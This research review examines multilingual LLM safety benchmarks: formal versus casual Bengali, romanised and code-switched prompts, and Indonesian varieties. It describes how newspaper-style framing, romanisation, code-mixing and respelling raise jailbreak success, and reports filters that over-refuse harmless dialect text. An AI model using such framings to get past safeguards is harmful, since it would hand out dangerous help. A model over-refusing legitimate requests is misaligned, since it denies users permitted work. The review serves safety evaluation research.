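Solving these gives a ≈ 730 and b ≈ 200. Roughly 70% of the pairs did not change, and among those that did, formal Bengali was the unsafe version nearly four times out of five. The reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵, but calculating it assumes that the 3,132 pairs are independent, when they come from only 174 pairs of prompts. If the request in the formal version of a prompt happens to be easier to answer, all 18 models will tend to show the same shift.

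### What changes along with the register

A harmless request in formal style might be "How do tea blenders in Sylhet prepare their mixtures, and what are the stages of the process?" A casual version might be "bro my aunt is coming over, how do the shops in Sylhet blend their tea? need help fast". The casual version changes the framing as well as the wording, since it adds a personal situation and no longer reads like a reporter's question.

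The two conditions fill only two cells of the four-version design that would separate wording from framing.

| | Newspaper framing | Personal plea for help |
|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | 63.3% unsafe | not tested |
| Casual wording | not tested | 45.8% unsafe |

The gap is the sum of a wording effect and a framing effect, and the data fit any split between them. Wording might account for all 17 points or for none. Formal wording could even lower the rate while framing raises it by more than 17 points. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from red teaming rest on comparing ASRs that are not comparable, and this gap could lead to the same mistake. Testing a casual message from a reporter and a formal letter from someone in trouble would supply the two missing combinations.

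The formal and casual versions of a prompt can also differ in content, as in one published pair about human trafficking. The casual version opens with what happened to one victim, while the formal version opens with a general question about how trafficking rings operate. Grok 4.3 partly answered the formal version and described the prompt's goal as legitimate awareness-raising. It refused the casual version and referred to the abuse described there. The difference in detail may have contributed to the refusal.

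References to real events may also affect the loose rate. Just over half of the prompts mention a specific Bangladeshi case. Naming a case raised the rate by 29.4 points for communal violence and lowered it by 16.3 points for acid attacks and burnings. Because large effects in opposite directions offset each other, the average change was only 0.8 points. If the formal and casual versions of a request differ in how prominently they mention a case, some of this effect will show up in the comparison between them.

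Script mixing is a less likely explanation. Across the benchmark, prompts with more Latin letters were somewhat more likely to get unsafe answers, even after the researchers controlled for model and condition. Casual prompts contain more Latin letters than formal ones, so any effect of script mixing should have narrowed the gap.

Tests in English offer some evidence about casual wording without the newspaper framing. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, found that rewording harmful English requests as questions, in slang or in uncommon dialects changed how often models refused them. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, repeated the test on newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled an average of 23.6% of harmful requests across six writing styles, against 23.2% in the original wording. GPT-5.5 fulfilled an average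 of 19.3% across the six styles, against 17.0% in the original wording, and 26.1% in slang. The original and reworded prompts may not have been run under identical settings, so small differences mean little. But casual English did not make GPT-5.5 safer, which gives some reason to suspect that the low rate in casual Bengali comes partly from the framing.

In the English institutional condition, posing as a researcher raised the loose rate by an average of 2.9 points, but the effect varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 57.8% to 97.0%, while Gemma 3 12B's fell from 89.0% to 44.2%. Islam and colleagues also attribute a 4.4-point difference between institutional English and institutional Bengali to authority, but both conditions include a claim of authority, so that comparison measures the effect of language.

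*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that claiming authority, as a lawyer or on behalf of a supreme court, made small models refuse more often. The effect remained after rewording, but its size changed. One model, Apertus, refused 34 of 200 requests with the original lawyer introduction and 57 with a paraphrase. BanglaSafe's framings would need to be tested with similar paraphrases before anyone could attribute an exact number of points to them.

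### Missing local vocabulary

Islam and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures in Bengali. One is that English safety data do not contain the terms Bangladeshis use for local harms. They searched twelve open datasets, with 80,587 distinct prompts, for 20 such terms. Of the 240 combinations of term and dataset, only one had a match, for "dowry", with no mention of Bangladesh. Methamphetamine appears 290 times in the datasets, but yaba, the methamphetamine tablets sold in Bangladesh, never appears. India appears 85 times and Bangladesh twice.

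Some of the comparisons are less fair than that one. The researchers contrast 177 mentions of money laundering with none of bKash, but money laundering is a crime and bKash is a payment company, so the name of an American payment service would be a better comparison. Ten of the twelve datasets are mainly for testing safety rather than training, although the two training datasets supply about 65% of the prompts. Developers of closed models do not publish most of their safety data, which may cover Bengali terms that the open datasets lack.

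If a model has learned to react to "methamphetamine" but not to "yaba", the same request could plausibly get past its refusals with the local word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmful English prompts that eight models had answered and added an alarming word that had no role in the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, but the experiment did not include Bengali.

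Other results in BanglaSafe suggest that vocabulary is at most part of the explanation. The categories most closely tied to local terms do not stand out. The loose rate was 58.2% for yaba and other narcotics, 56.3% for mobile payment fraud and 53.7% for hundi, an informal system of money transfer. Child marriage and trafficking, which have familiar English names, had rates of 61.4% and 59.6%. The categories may differ in other ways, but a strong vocabulary effect should still be visible in these rates.

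Guard models usually identified the requests as harmful. Given the prompts without the answers, Llama Guard 4 flagged 96.6% of the formal Bengali prompts, 88.9% of the casual ones and 92.5% of the direct English ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open classifier from OpenAI, also flagged more formal prompts than casual ones. The chat models may not have learned the same information as these guards, but local terms did not prevent either classifier from detecting the harm.

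As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the vocabulary gap also cannot explain why formal Bengali did worse than casual Bengali, because both versions use the same local terms. Replacing a local term with its well-known equivalent, and changing nothing else, would test the vocabulary explanation.

### Harmful requests read as journalism

Their other explanation addresses the gap directly. A model may treat a request in the style of a Bengali newspaper as an assignment to write an article. Investigative articles usually explain how a crime works, so the harmful information appears as part of the story. One author read 200 formal Bengali answers labelled partial or harmful and found that 194 (97%) used the newspaper format. Many had invented bylines, section headings, quotes from experts and a note on sources. Gemma 4 answered one formal request about online fraud with a draft report for a named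 daily newspaper, but refused the casual version as a request for help with cybercrime.

This fits the rates well, because formal Bengali has the largest share of partial answers, at about 50%, and an article would tend to name methods and institutions without giving a usable script.

But the sample contains only unsafe answers to formal prompts, from the five models and five categories with the highest rates, and there is no comparison group of safe answers. If safe answers to formal prompts were also mostly in newspaper format, the format would not explain why some answers were unsafe. BanglaSafe also does not include newspaper-style English. If that style raised the loose rate as much in English as in Bengali, the 13-point rise from direct English to formal Bengali would be mostly an effect of genre rather than language.

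The labelling rules also contribute to the result. Under one of the judge's 17 tie-breaking rules, an answer written as a publishable article counts as partial, not as policy, if it names tactics or sources. The rule makes sense, because a model should not be able to give harmful help just by adding a headline. But real newspapers also describe how frauds and trafficking rings operate, often to warn readers. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a harmful request asks and producing something that could cause harm. Some of the partial answers in formal Bengali may do what the request asks without adding much to what a reader could find in the press. The strict rate avoids this problem, but it ignores general information that could still help someone.

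### How far to trust the labels

Two people labelled a sample of 300 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The next table gives Cohen's kappa for them and for the automatic judges.

| Who is compared | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | safe or unsafe | 0.586 |
| The two people | all four | 0.286 |
| Claude judge and first person | safe or unsafe | 0.666 |
| Claude judge and second person | safe or unsafe | 0.557 |
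| Claude judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro | safe or unsafe | 0.787 |
| Claude judge and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | safe or unsafe | 0.667 |
| Claude judge and Llama Guard 4 | safe or unsafe | 0.014 |

"Unsafe" in the human and Claude labels means partial or harmful, as in the loose rate. The judge's labels matched the two people's labels about as well as those matched each other. With all four labels, the two people agreed much less, which Islam and colleagues attribute mainly to the distinction between partial and harmful. The strict rate depends entirely on that distinction, so the finding that models are safer in Bengali by that rate is less secure than its size suggests.

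A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, relabelled every answer and put the overall loose rate at 50.0%, against 53.6% for Claude. The two judges ranked the models almost identically. GPT-OSS-Safeguard gives some independent support for the gap between styles. It flagged 74.4% of the formal Bengali answers it classified, 53.3% of the casual ones and 54.0% of the direct English answers. These figures are rougher than the main ones because only about two-thirds of all answers had labels from both GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Claude.

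Llama Guard 4 flagged just 15.4% of answers, close to the share that Claude labelled fully harmful. The researchers therefore attribute its disagreement with Claude to a stricter threshold. A threshold alone would not produce so low a kappa. If Llama Guard had flagged only answers that Claude also considered unsafe, the two would have agreed on about 62% of answers, with 47.5% expected by chance, and

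κ = (0.618 − 0.475) ÷ (1 − 0.475) ≈ 0.27

The actual value of 0.014 means that Claude was hardly more likely to consider an answer unsafe if Llama Guard had flagged it. Llama Guard may have a stricter threshold than Claude, but it also seems to respond to different features of the answers.

The loose rate was also higher for prompts that Claude generated (56.9%) than for prompts that people wrote (47.6%). Slight differences in the mix of the five conditions account for less than half a percentage point of this difference. Perhaps the generated prompts state the request more explicitly, or are closer to a model's version of each style. About two-thirds of the pairs behind the 17-point gap are generated. The rates for the two groups combine all five conditions, so they do not show whether the gap is as large in prompts that people wrote.

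### No harmless requests

BanglaSafe contains only harmful prompts, which is common in Bengali safety data. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reuses BanglaSafe's three Bengali conditions and adds harmless requests from another source, because the safety datasets it combines contain so few. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) includes both harmless prompts and sensitive ones that deserve a helpful answer.

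Without such prompts, the lower rate in casual Bengali has at least three possible explanations, and only the first would be good for people who write this way. Models may recognise harmful requests more reliably when the writer asks for personal help. They may refuse casual pleas more often in general, including harmless ones. Or they may understand casual Bengali less well and give vaguer answers.

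Testing harmless newspaper-style requests is just as necessary. A developer could probably lower the 63.3% rate by training models to refuse requests that look like crime reporting, but Bengali journalists would then lose help with legitimate work. Islam and colleagues leave this test to future research. It would need pairs of newspaper-style prompts about the same crime, one asking for usable methods and the other for facts a reporter could responsibly print.

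## Roman letters and mixed languages in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu

For BanglaShield, published in October 2026, Kabir and colleagues took existing Bengali prompts and changed only the written form. This removed most of the differences in framing and content that can exist between formal and casual prompts. Each prompt appears in Bengali script, in Latin letters, and in Bengali with some words swapped for English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Romanisation made six models worse at recognising unsafe prompts and at answering them appropriately, while swapping words had little effect.

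### One request in three written forms

The test set has 2,049 prompts, of which 698 are safe and 1,351 are unsafe. They come from six sources, and 108 are from BanglaSafe. Each unsafe prompt is classed as offensive (insulting, but not asking for harmful help), harmful or severe.

The researchers had each model label the prompts and, in a separate test, answer the unsafe ones. Two judge models decided whether each answer was appropriate, and a third settled disagreements. An appropriate answer to a harmful or severe prompt refuses, redirects the user or gives only information that reduces harm. An offensive prompt should normally get a useful answer. These are the averages for the six models.

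| | Bengali script | Romanised | Code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts labelled safe (%) | 47.0 | 63.4 | 49.1 |
| Appropriate answers to unsafe prompts (%) | 78.3 | 68.0 | 77.0 |

Romanisation made every model except Gemma 4 31B significantly worse at labelling prompts. Gemma labelled 47.4% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script and 49.1% in Latin letters. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 35.8% to 54.4%.

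The 47.0% figure probably overstates how much danger the models miss. Kabir and colleagues labelled each prompt based on its category in the original dataset, without checking prompts individually. For example, they counted all the mental-health prompts from XSafety as harmful, while *BanglaVeilGuard*, which also draws on XSafety, treats questions about mental-health support as acceptable. The differences between written forms are more reliable, since all three versions of a prompt share a label.

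Dedicated guard models also had trouble with romanised text. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 60.4% in Latin letters, and IndicGuard, built for Indian languages, went from 30.3% to 62.9%. Llama Guard 3 seemed to improve slightly, from 57.3% to 51.8%, but it flagged more romanised text in general, including 19.8% of harmless prompts, against 1.0% in Bengali script.

### Command A+ and the difference between missing harm and helping with it

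Cohere's Command A+ labelled 87.8% of romanised unsafe prompts as safe, the worst result of the six models. Yet it complied with fewer harmful requests in Latin letters than in Bengali script. The offensive prompts help explain this, because a model that understands them should usually be able to answer usefully. Each cell below gives the percentage in Bengali script and then in Latin letters. The last column covers harmful and severe prompts.

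| Model | Unsafe prompts labelled safe | Appropriate answers to offensive prompts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 49.2 → 87.8 | 71.0 → 25.2 | 32.0 → 17.8 |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6 → 67.4 | 75.8 → 32.8 | 39.8 → 21.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 → 61.2 | 84.7 → 83.8 | 44.2 → 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 → 54.4 | 76.4 → 73.3 | 24.3 → 29.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 → 60.7 | 80.3 → 79.6 | 37.3 → 41.1 |
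| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 → 49.1 | 81.5 → 85.4 | 37.2 → 40.5 |

Command A+ and TigerLLM, a model trained for Bengali, became much worse at answering offensive prompts when the prompts were romanised. They probably failed to understand much of the romanised text, and so also gave less help with harmful requests. About 69% of Command A+'s answers to romanised harmful and severe prompts were appropriate and 18% were compliant, so at least 13% were neither.

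The other four models handled offensive prompts about as well as before but complied with harmful ones more often. For example, GPT-4.1 mini wrote misinformation about a political candidate when asked in Roman letters but refused the same request in Bengali script. The narrow-coverage hypothesis predicts this pattern for models that can read the text.

Averaging all six models hides this split. Mean harmful compliance fell slightly under romanisation, from 35.8% to 34.0%. Without Command A+ and TigerLLM, it rose from 35.8% to 41.1%.

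The compliance figures are the least reliable in the study. The two main judges agreed in only 48.2% of cases on whether a model had complied, and they often disagreed because they treated partial help or redirection differently. They agreed in 81.9% of cases on whether an answer was appropriate. The share of appropriate answers to severe prompts also fell for the four models, including from 68.3% to 51.9% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 92.6% to 81.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

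Romanised Bengali is hard to read partly because it has no standard spelling. It also loses distinctions that Bengali script keeps, such as those between long and short vowels and between several consonants that people all write as "s". Some models answered a different question from the one in the prompt, much as GPT-4 misread many requests in romanised Arabic.

The romanised prompts may still be easier than real ones. A single translation model produced them all, and nobody checked them by hand. People abbreviate and spell less consistently than a program does.

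### Word swaps and real code-switching

The small effect of code-switching in BanglaShield may not apply to the way people mix languages, because a program mixed the languages in its prompts. The program translated each Bengali prompt into English, Hindi or Urdu, matched the words in the two versions, and replaced about 40% of the Bengali words with their translations. It kept the Bengali word order and ignored grammar.

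Bilingual speakers follow rules when they switch languages. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), describes a common account in which one language, the matrix language, supplies the grammatical frame and the other supplies words for it. Another rule is that speakers switch at points where the word order of both languages matches.

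In one harmless BanglaShield sample about asking a seller for help, the program replaced the Bengali for "seller's" with "seller", dropping an ending that Bengali grammar requires before the next word. It also turned the word for "help" into "for". A bilingual writer would probably have kept the ending, with something like "seller-er". Hindi and Urdu words also stayed in their own scripts, so some prompts mix Bengali letters with Devanagari or Arabic ones, which few people would type.

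The language of the inserted words made little difference. The models' mean macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by 2.6 points with English words, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu. Kabir and colleagues conclude that the change of form itself causes the drop. But garbled words like the "for" above could also have caused a drop this small.

BanglaShield also has no prompts that are both romanised and mixed with English. According to Gupta and colleagues, much of the research on South Asian code-switching concerns that combination.

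### Training on one form and testing on the others

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier, which shares the BanglaShield name. It has 237 million parameters, far fewer than the chat models, and builds on MuRIL, which Google pretrained on text in Indian languages, some of it romanised. The researchers trained one version on each of the three written forms and a fourth on all three together, then tested every version on every form. These are the macro-F1 scores.

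| Training data | Bengali script | Code-switched | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-switched only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training carried over fairly well between Bengali script and code-switched text, which share most of their words and letters, but poorly to and from romanised text. The version trained only on Bengali script correctly labelled 43.3% of romanised prompts, while always answering "safe" would have been correct for 34.1%.

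This experiment varies the training data directly, which tests of finished chat models cannot do. But it uses a classifier, and a large chat model may carry what it learns from one script to another more easily.

The classifier trained on all three forms mislabelled at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as safe, a far lower rate than any chat model's. Part of this advantage comes from the test setup, because the classifier had trained on prompts from the same six sources, labelled under the same rules, while the chat models were given only the names of the four labels. In addition, 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are customer complaints built from product reviews with fixed templates, which are easy to recognise.

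The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate for the other 122 safe prompts, but the published scores allow an estimate. The classifier labelled every customer complaint correctly, so all its false alarms came from those 122 prompts. There were about 17 false alarms in Bengali script (14%) and 23 in Latin letters (19%). These rates are much higher than the overall scores suggest, and a filter that wrongly blocked so many ordinary questions would be a nuisance.

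### A filter that holds back harmless dialect

The false alarms in *BanglaVeilGuard* affected some forms of Bengali more than others. It has 2,366 prompts in six forms: standard, romanised, romanised with English words ("Banglish"), Bengali script with English words, noisy (misspelt and informal) and dialectal. Its filter checks a prompt before the chat model sees it, in four steps:

1. It keeps the original prompt and adds cleaned-up versions, for example with Bengali equivalents for common romanised words.
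2. It counts words and short strings of characters in all the versions.
3. A simple statistical classifier turns these counts into three probabilities: that the prompt is unsafe, safe, or sensitive but acceptable.
4. The filter refuses the prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 43%. If the highest of the three probabilities is 55% or less, it holds the prompt for review. Otherwise the chat model answers.

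The filter holds a prompt for review when no category has a probability above 55%. In the experiments, held prompts got a standard refusal or a request for clarification. This rule can block a prompt even when the classifier's probabilities favor answering it. For example, a message might have a 50% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of being sensitive but acceptable, and a 10% chance of being unsafe. There is a 90% chance that the model should answer, but the filter holds the message because no single probability is above 55%. Unfamiliar spelling and dialect words tend to spread the probabilities across categories, which makes this more likely.

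The next table gives over-refusal for Claude Opus 4.8 alone and for two models behind the filter, in percent.

| Form of Bengali | Claude alone | Claude with filter | TigerLLM 1B with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| Romanised | 6.7 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Romanised with English words | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Bengali script with English words | 0.0 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Noisy | 0.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
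| Dialectal | 0.0 | 73.3 | 60.7 |

Two other models behind the filter also had an over-refusal rate of 73.3% on dialect, but these results add little independent support because the same filter screened the same kind of prompts before any of the models answered.

The samples are also smaller than they appear. The paper reports a test set of 354 prompts, but in every run except the filtered TigerLLM 1B run, the percentages and confidence intervals for each form match 16 unsafe and 15 harmless prompts. Claude's rise from 40.0% in standard Bengali to 73.3% in dialect would then be from 6 to 11 refusals of 15 harmless prompts. The TigerLLM run, which fits the full test set, had 10 refusals out of 30 in standard Bengali and 17 out of 28 in dialect. Dialect therefore probably has an effect, but its size is uncertain.

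The dialect prompts come from a dataset of regional hate speech and are not translations of the standard prompts. The published sample is a comment that expresses an opinion and makes no request. The filter may have reacted to the type of text as well as to the dialect.

### Failure rates near 100%

The paper claims that, without the filter, Claude Opus 4.8 and two small Bengali models failed on 93.8% to 100% of unsafe prompts. The filter reduced each model's failure rate to 6.3%.

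The scoring program counts an answer as a failure if it finds no refusal or redirection phrase, so irrelevant text, a safe answer in unexpected words and real help with a crime all count as failures. The two Bengali models, BanglaLLama and TituLLM, had a 100% failure rate in every form and never refused a harmless prompt, but a model that produced only nonsense would get the same scores.

Claude was at a further disadvantage because the researchers limited its answers to 128 tokens. Many answers reached that limit, so the program may have missed refusals that would have come later. Some prompts labelled "unsafe" also hardly fit that label. One published example is a question about the model's protections against attempts to extract its instructions, and a straightforward answer would count as a successful attack.

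Latif and colleagues found that the same Claude model fulfilled 23.2% of harmful requests in English. Their prompts were different, but if the 93.8% rate in standard Bengali were real, the gap would still be surprisingly large. The unfiltered results are best read as the share of answers without a recognised refusal phrase. Part of the drop to 6.3% is automatic, because the filter replaces most answers with a refusal that the program recognises.

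### Roman Urdu and IndicJR

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether Latin letters make models less safe. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, found that most models missed more signs of danger in romanised Urdu. The researchers wrote 400 messages with a model's help, each in English, in romanised Urdu mixed with English, and in romanised Urdu alone, and three bilingual speakers checked them. Seven models then classified each message by whether it showed a risk such as suicidal thoughts, severe distress, threats or manipulation.

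The results are clearest for indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts. On average, the models detected 93% of these messages in English, 81% in romanised Urdu and 67% in the mixed version. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell from 81% in English to 30% in the mixed version.

Across all four types of message, the advantage for English is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Grok's reasoning model all did slightly better in romanised Urdu alone, although the summary describes detection as consistently highest in English. GPT-4o mini detected 80% in romanised Urdu and 72% in English. The test includes no harmless messages, so a model that answered "yes" every time would get a perfect score. Some messages are also so mild that "no" seems reasonable, including one about a person who treats disagreement as needless drama.

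There is also no version in Urdu script, so the results do not separate the effect of romanisation from the effect of switching from English to Urdu. *Script Gap* (2025) compares scripts more directly, using real messages to a maternal health service in five Indian languages and Nepali, and also reports worse results for romanised text. However, it tested how well models sorted messages by medical need, not whether they refused harmful requests.

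Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, appear to have found the opposite. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and required each answer to follow a fixed format that included a decision to comply, refuse or abstain. On average, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time in native scripts, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in their "mixed" prompts, which alternate between native-script and romanised lines of the same language.

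But a "successful attack" in this test is usually harmless. The prompts combine ordinary Wikipedia passages with manipulative instructions, and a model that agrees to do the task counts as jailbroken. A lower success rate could therefore mean that models were less willing or less able to do harmless work in romanised text. An answer in the wrong format counts as abstaining, so a model that misunderstood the task could also appear safe.

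The fixed format causes many refusals on its own. GPT-4o refused 65.4% of plain, harmless tasks when it had to use the format and none when it could answer freely. In the free-text test, nearly every model accepted nearly every harmless task, even with manipulative instructions, so that test could not show a difference between scripts.

It is also unclear how the researchers calculated success, because the published rates of success (92.2%) and abstention (39.6%) for Llama 3.1 405B add up to more than 100%. The effect of romanisation ranged from a drop of 64 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B to almost no change for Sarvam 1, an Indian model that usually failed to follow the format.

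The two studies disagree mostly because they count responses differently when the model has not understood the prompt. BanglaShield uses both methods, so Command A+ can look either much worse or much safer in Latin letters.

| Measure | What a confused model is likely to do | How this counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jamil and Rafi: risk detected | say no, or give no clear answer | less safe |
| Kabir and colleagues: unsafe prompt labelled safe | choose "safe" | less safe |
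| Kabir and colleagues: harmful compliance | answer off topic | safer |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri: success under a fixed format | abstain or break the format | safer |

Of these four measures, only harmful compliance shows whether models give more dangerous help in Latin letters. It rose by 3 to 9 percentage points in the four BanglaShield models that still understood the text.

### Hindi mixed with English

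Studies of code-switching have reported much larger effects than BanglaShield did. An early one, *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), tested an extreme case, using versions of Deng and colleagues' MultiJail prompts that mixed up to ten languages, with an average of nearly eight per prompt. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 13.7% in English to 26.0% in the mixed version, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 16.3% to 33.6%. Claude 3 Sonnet's rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%, and was higher in plain Korean (13.4%) than in the mixed version.

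For the two models tested with different numbers of languages, the attack success rate (ASR) rose as more languages were mixed. Mixing also reduced comprehension. GPT-4o gave relevant answers to 98.9% of harmless questions in English but 83.2% of mixed ones. Much of the rise in ASR may come from the individual languages, since GPT-4o's ASR was already 21.0% in Javanese alone. People do not write in eight languages at once, so the results are mainly of historical interest as an early sign that mixing could weaken refusals.

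Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested a more natural kind of mixing. Each prompt combined English with one other language, which made up about 60% of the prompt, in a grammatical frame like the one Gupta and colleagues describe. These are the ASRs for prompts about widely recognised harms, before and after mixing, in percent.

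| Languages mixed | Phi 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English | 5.4 → 74.2 | 39.2 → 65.3 | 18.9 → 73.1 |
| Bengali and English | 2.7 → 65.3 | 40.5 → 59.4 | 20.3 → 64.2 |
| German and English | 8.1 → 84.3 | 16.2 → 57.5 | 18.9 → 69.6 |

These rises are far larger than any in BanglaShield. The models' small size and the more natural grammar may explain some of the difference. The comparison is also less controlled. The paper mostly describes the original prompts as English, so the mixed versions replace most of the words with another language, and the published Hindi and Bengali examples are also in Latin letters.

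The two sets of results may not cover the same prompts. Every rate for the original prompts corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 74, but most of the rates for the mixed prompts do not. GPT-4o judged all the answers, and the researchers did not measure comprehension separately. The effect has the same direction across languages and models, but a rise from 5% to 74% is too large to attribute to code-switching alone on this evidence.

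### The tokenisation explanation

Several of these papers suggest that tokenisation causes the failures. A model's tokeniser usually keeps a common word as one token but splits an unfamiliar one into pieces. The Bengali word for assistance could appear in Latin letters as "sohayota", "shohayota" or "sahayata", and each spelling may split differently. If safety training has linked refusal mainly to the usual tokens for a dangerous word, other tokens may trigger refusal less strongly. Pretraining may still enable the model to interpret the word correctly and answer the request.

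One way to look for this is attribution, which estimates how much each word in a prompt contributed to the answer. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a Hindi word for damage in a mixed prompt scored 0.33, while its counterpart in the English prompt scored 0.92. But the model deflected the English question and answered the mixed one, so the scores refer to two different answers. The lower score may therefore be a result of the change in behaviour rather than its cause.

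Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, avoided this problem by measuring how much each word contributed to the same refusal. They found that respelled words split into different tokens and contributed less. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and from prompts they chose because respelling had changed the outcome.

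Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that attack success has a correlation of about 0.3 with both the share of Latin letters in the text and the number of bytes per character. Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success. The two measures also largely overlap, because computers store a Latin letter in one byte and a Bengali or Hindi character in three. The correlations show that script matters somewhat, but not that tokens are the reason.

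Other evidence suggests that splitting is not the main cause. Tokenisers often break words in Bengali or Hindi script into many small pieces. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which romanising such text improved a model's performance, because Latin letters overlap more with the English vocabulary it handles best. If splitting alone weakened refusals, native scripts might well do worse than romanised text. Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between a translated prompt's length in tokens and its extra difficulty. Jamil and Rafi's models missed more suicidal messages in mixed text, which contains ordinary English words, than in romanised Urdu alone. Mixing German with English raised ASR as much as mixing Hindi with English did, although German is normally written in Latin letters and has a standard spelling.

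The training experiment with the BanglaShield classifier helps to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of the training data. All four versions used the same tokeniser, so they all split a given romanised prompt into the same pieces. Macro-F1 on romanised prompts was 39.4 after training on Bengali script alone and 84.4 after training on all three forms. At least for this classifier, unfamiliar tokens were a problem mainly because the training data had not included them.

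## Safety training in formal Indonesian tested on casual and regional speech

Kabir and colleagues varied the training data of a small classifier, and Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on chat models in *IndoSafety*. They trained three models on safe answers in formal Indonesian alone, then tested them in formal and colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages. Unsafe answers became much rarer in nearly every case, including in varieties missing from the training data. But the test included no harmless requests, so the models may simply have started refusing more requests of all kinds.

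Few language varieties in Southeast Asia have their own safety data, so it matters a great deal whether this kind of training carries over to them. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a set of guard models for the region, supports eight languages and leaves out more than 700 other languages and dialects because they lack benchmarks.

### Five versions of 500 prompts

Azmi and colleagues first assembled 2,514 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian. More than half came from two English datasets. Google's software translated these prompts, and a native speaker corrected the translations and replaced foreign names, terms and units with Indonesian ones. The researchers also wrote 321 prompts on Indonesian subjects such as local religions and ethnic groups, and used a language model, QwQ-32B, to expand this set to 1,042.

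They then set aside 500 prompts for testing, balanced across kinds of harm. GPT-4o drafted the colloquial Indonesian versions, and Google Translate drafted the Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau ones. One native speaker per variety compared each draft with the formal original and corrected it.

Colloquial Indonesian is a register of Indonesian, while the other three are separate languages. "How do I make tea?" is "Bagaimana cara membuat teh?" in formal Indonesian, "Gimana cara bikin teh?" in colloquial Indonesian and "Piye carane gawe teh?" in Javanese.

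The editors worked from the formal text, so the colloquial prompts should differ less in framing from their formal versions than the casual Bengali prompts did from theirs. But an edited prompt may read more like the formal original than a real casual message would. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) argues that safety prompts for Southeast Asia need native authors because translations miss linguistic and cultural nuance.

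### Yes/no questions for the judge

GPT-4o judged each answer using two or three yes/no questions for the relevant kind of harm, and the answer counted as unsafe if any response was "yes". For malicious uses, the questions were whether the answer contained information that the public should not have, broke Indonesian law, or could do harm if misused. For misinformation, one question was whether the topic was best left to a certified expert such as a doctor, so a correct medical answer could count as unsafe.

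Longer answers also give the judge more to flag. This may partly explain the high rates for Sailor2, a Southeast Asian model whose formal Indonesian answers averaged 2,154 characters, nearly twice the length of any other model's.

People labelled 100 formal and 100 colloquial answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 of the formal ones and 94 of the colloquial ones. GPT-4o missed 4 of the 17 formal answers that people considered unsafe and 5 of the 13 colloquial ones. If it misses a larger share in colloquial Indonesian, the colloquial rates below are too low, but these samples are too small to tell.

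Azmi and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's judgments in the regional languages. The three models whose replies they examined mostly answered in the language of the prompt, so GPT-4o had to judge Javanese and Sundanese text. The missing check would have mattered less in the Arabic tests, because the models nearly always replied in Modern Standard Arabic.

### Unsafe rates before training

These are the percentages of unsafe answers. A dash means that the researchers left out a language because the model did not support it.

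| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| SeaLLMs 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| SEA-LION 8B | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – | – |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
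| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |

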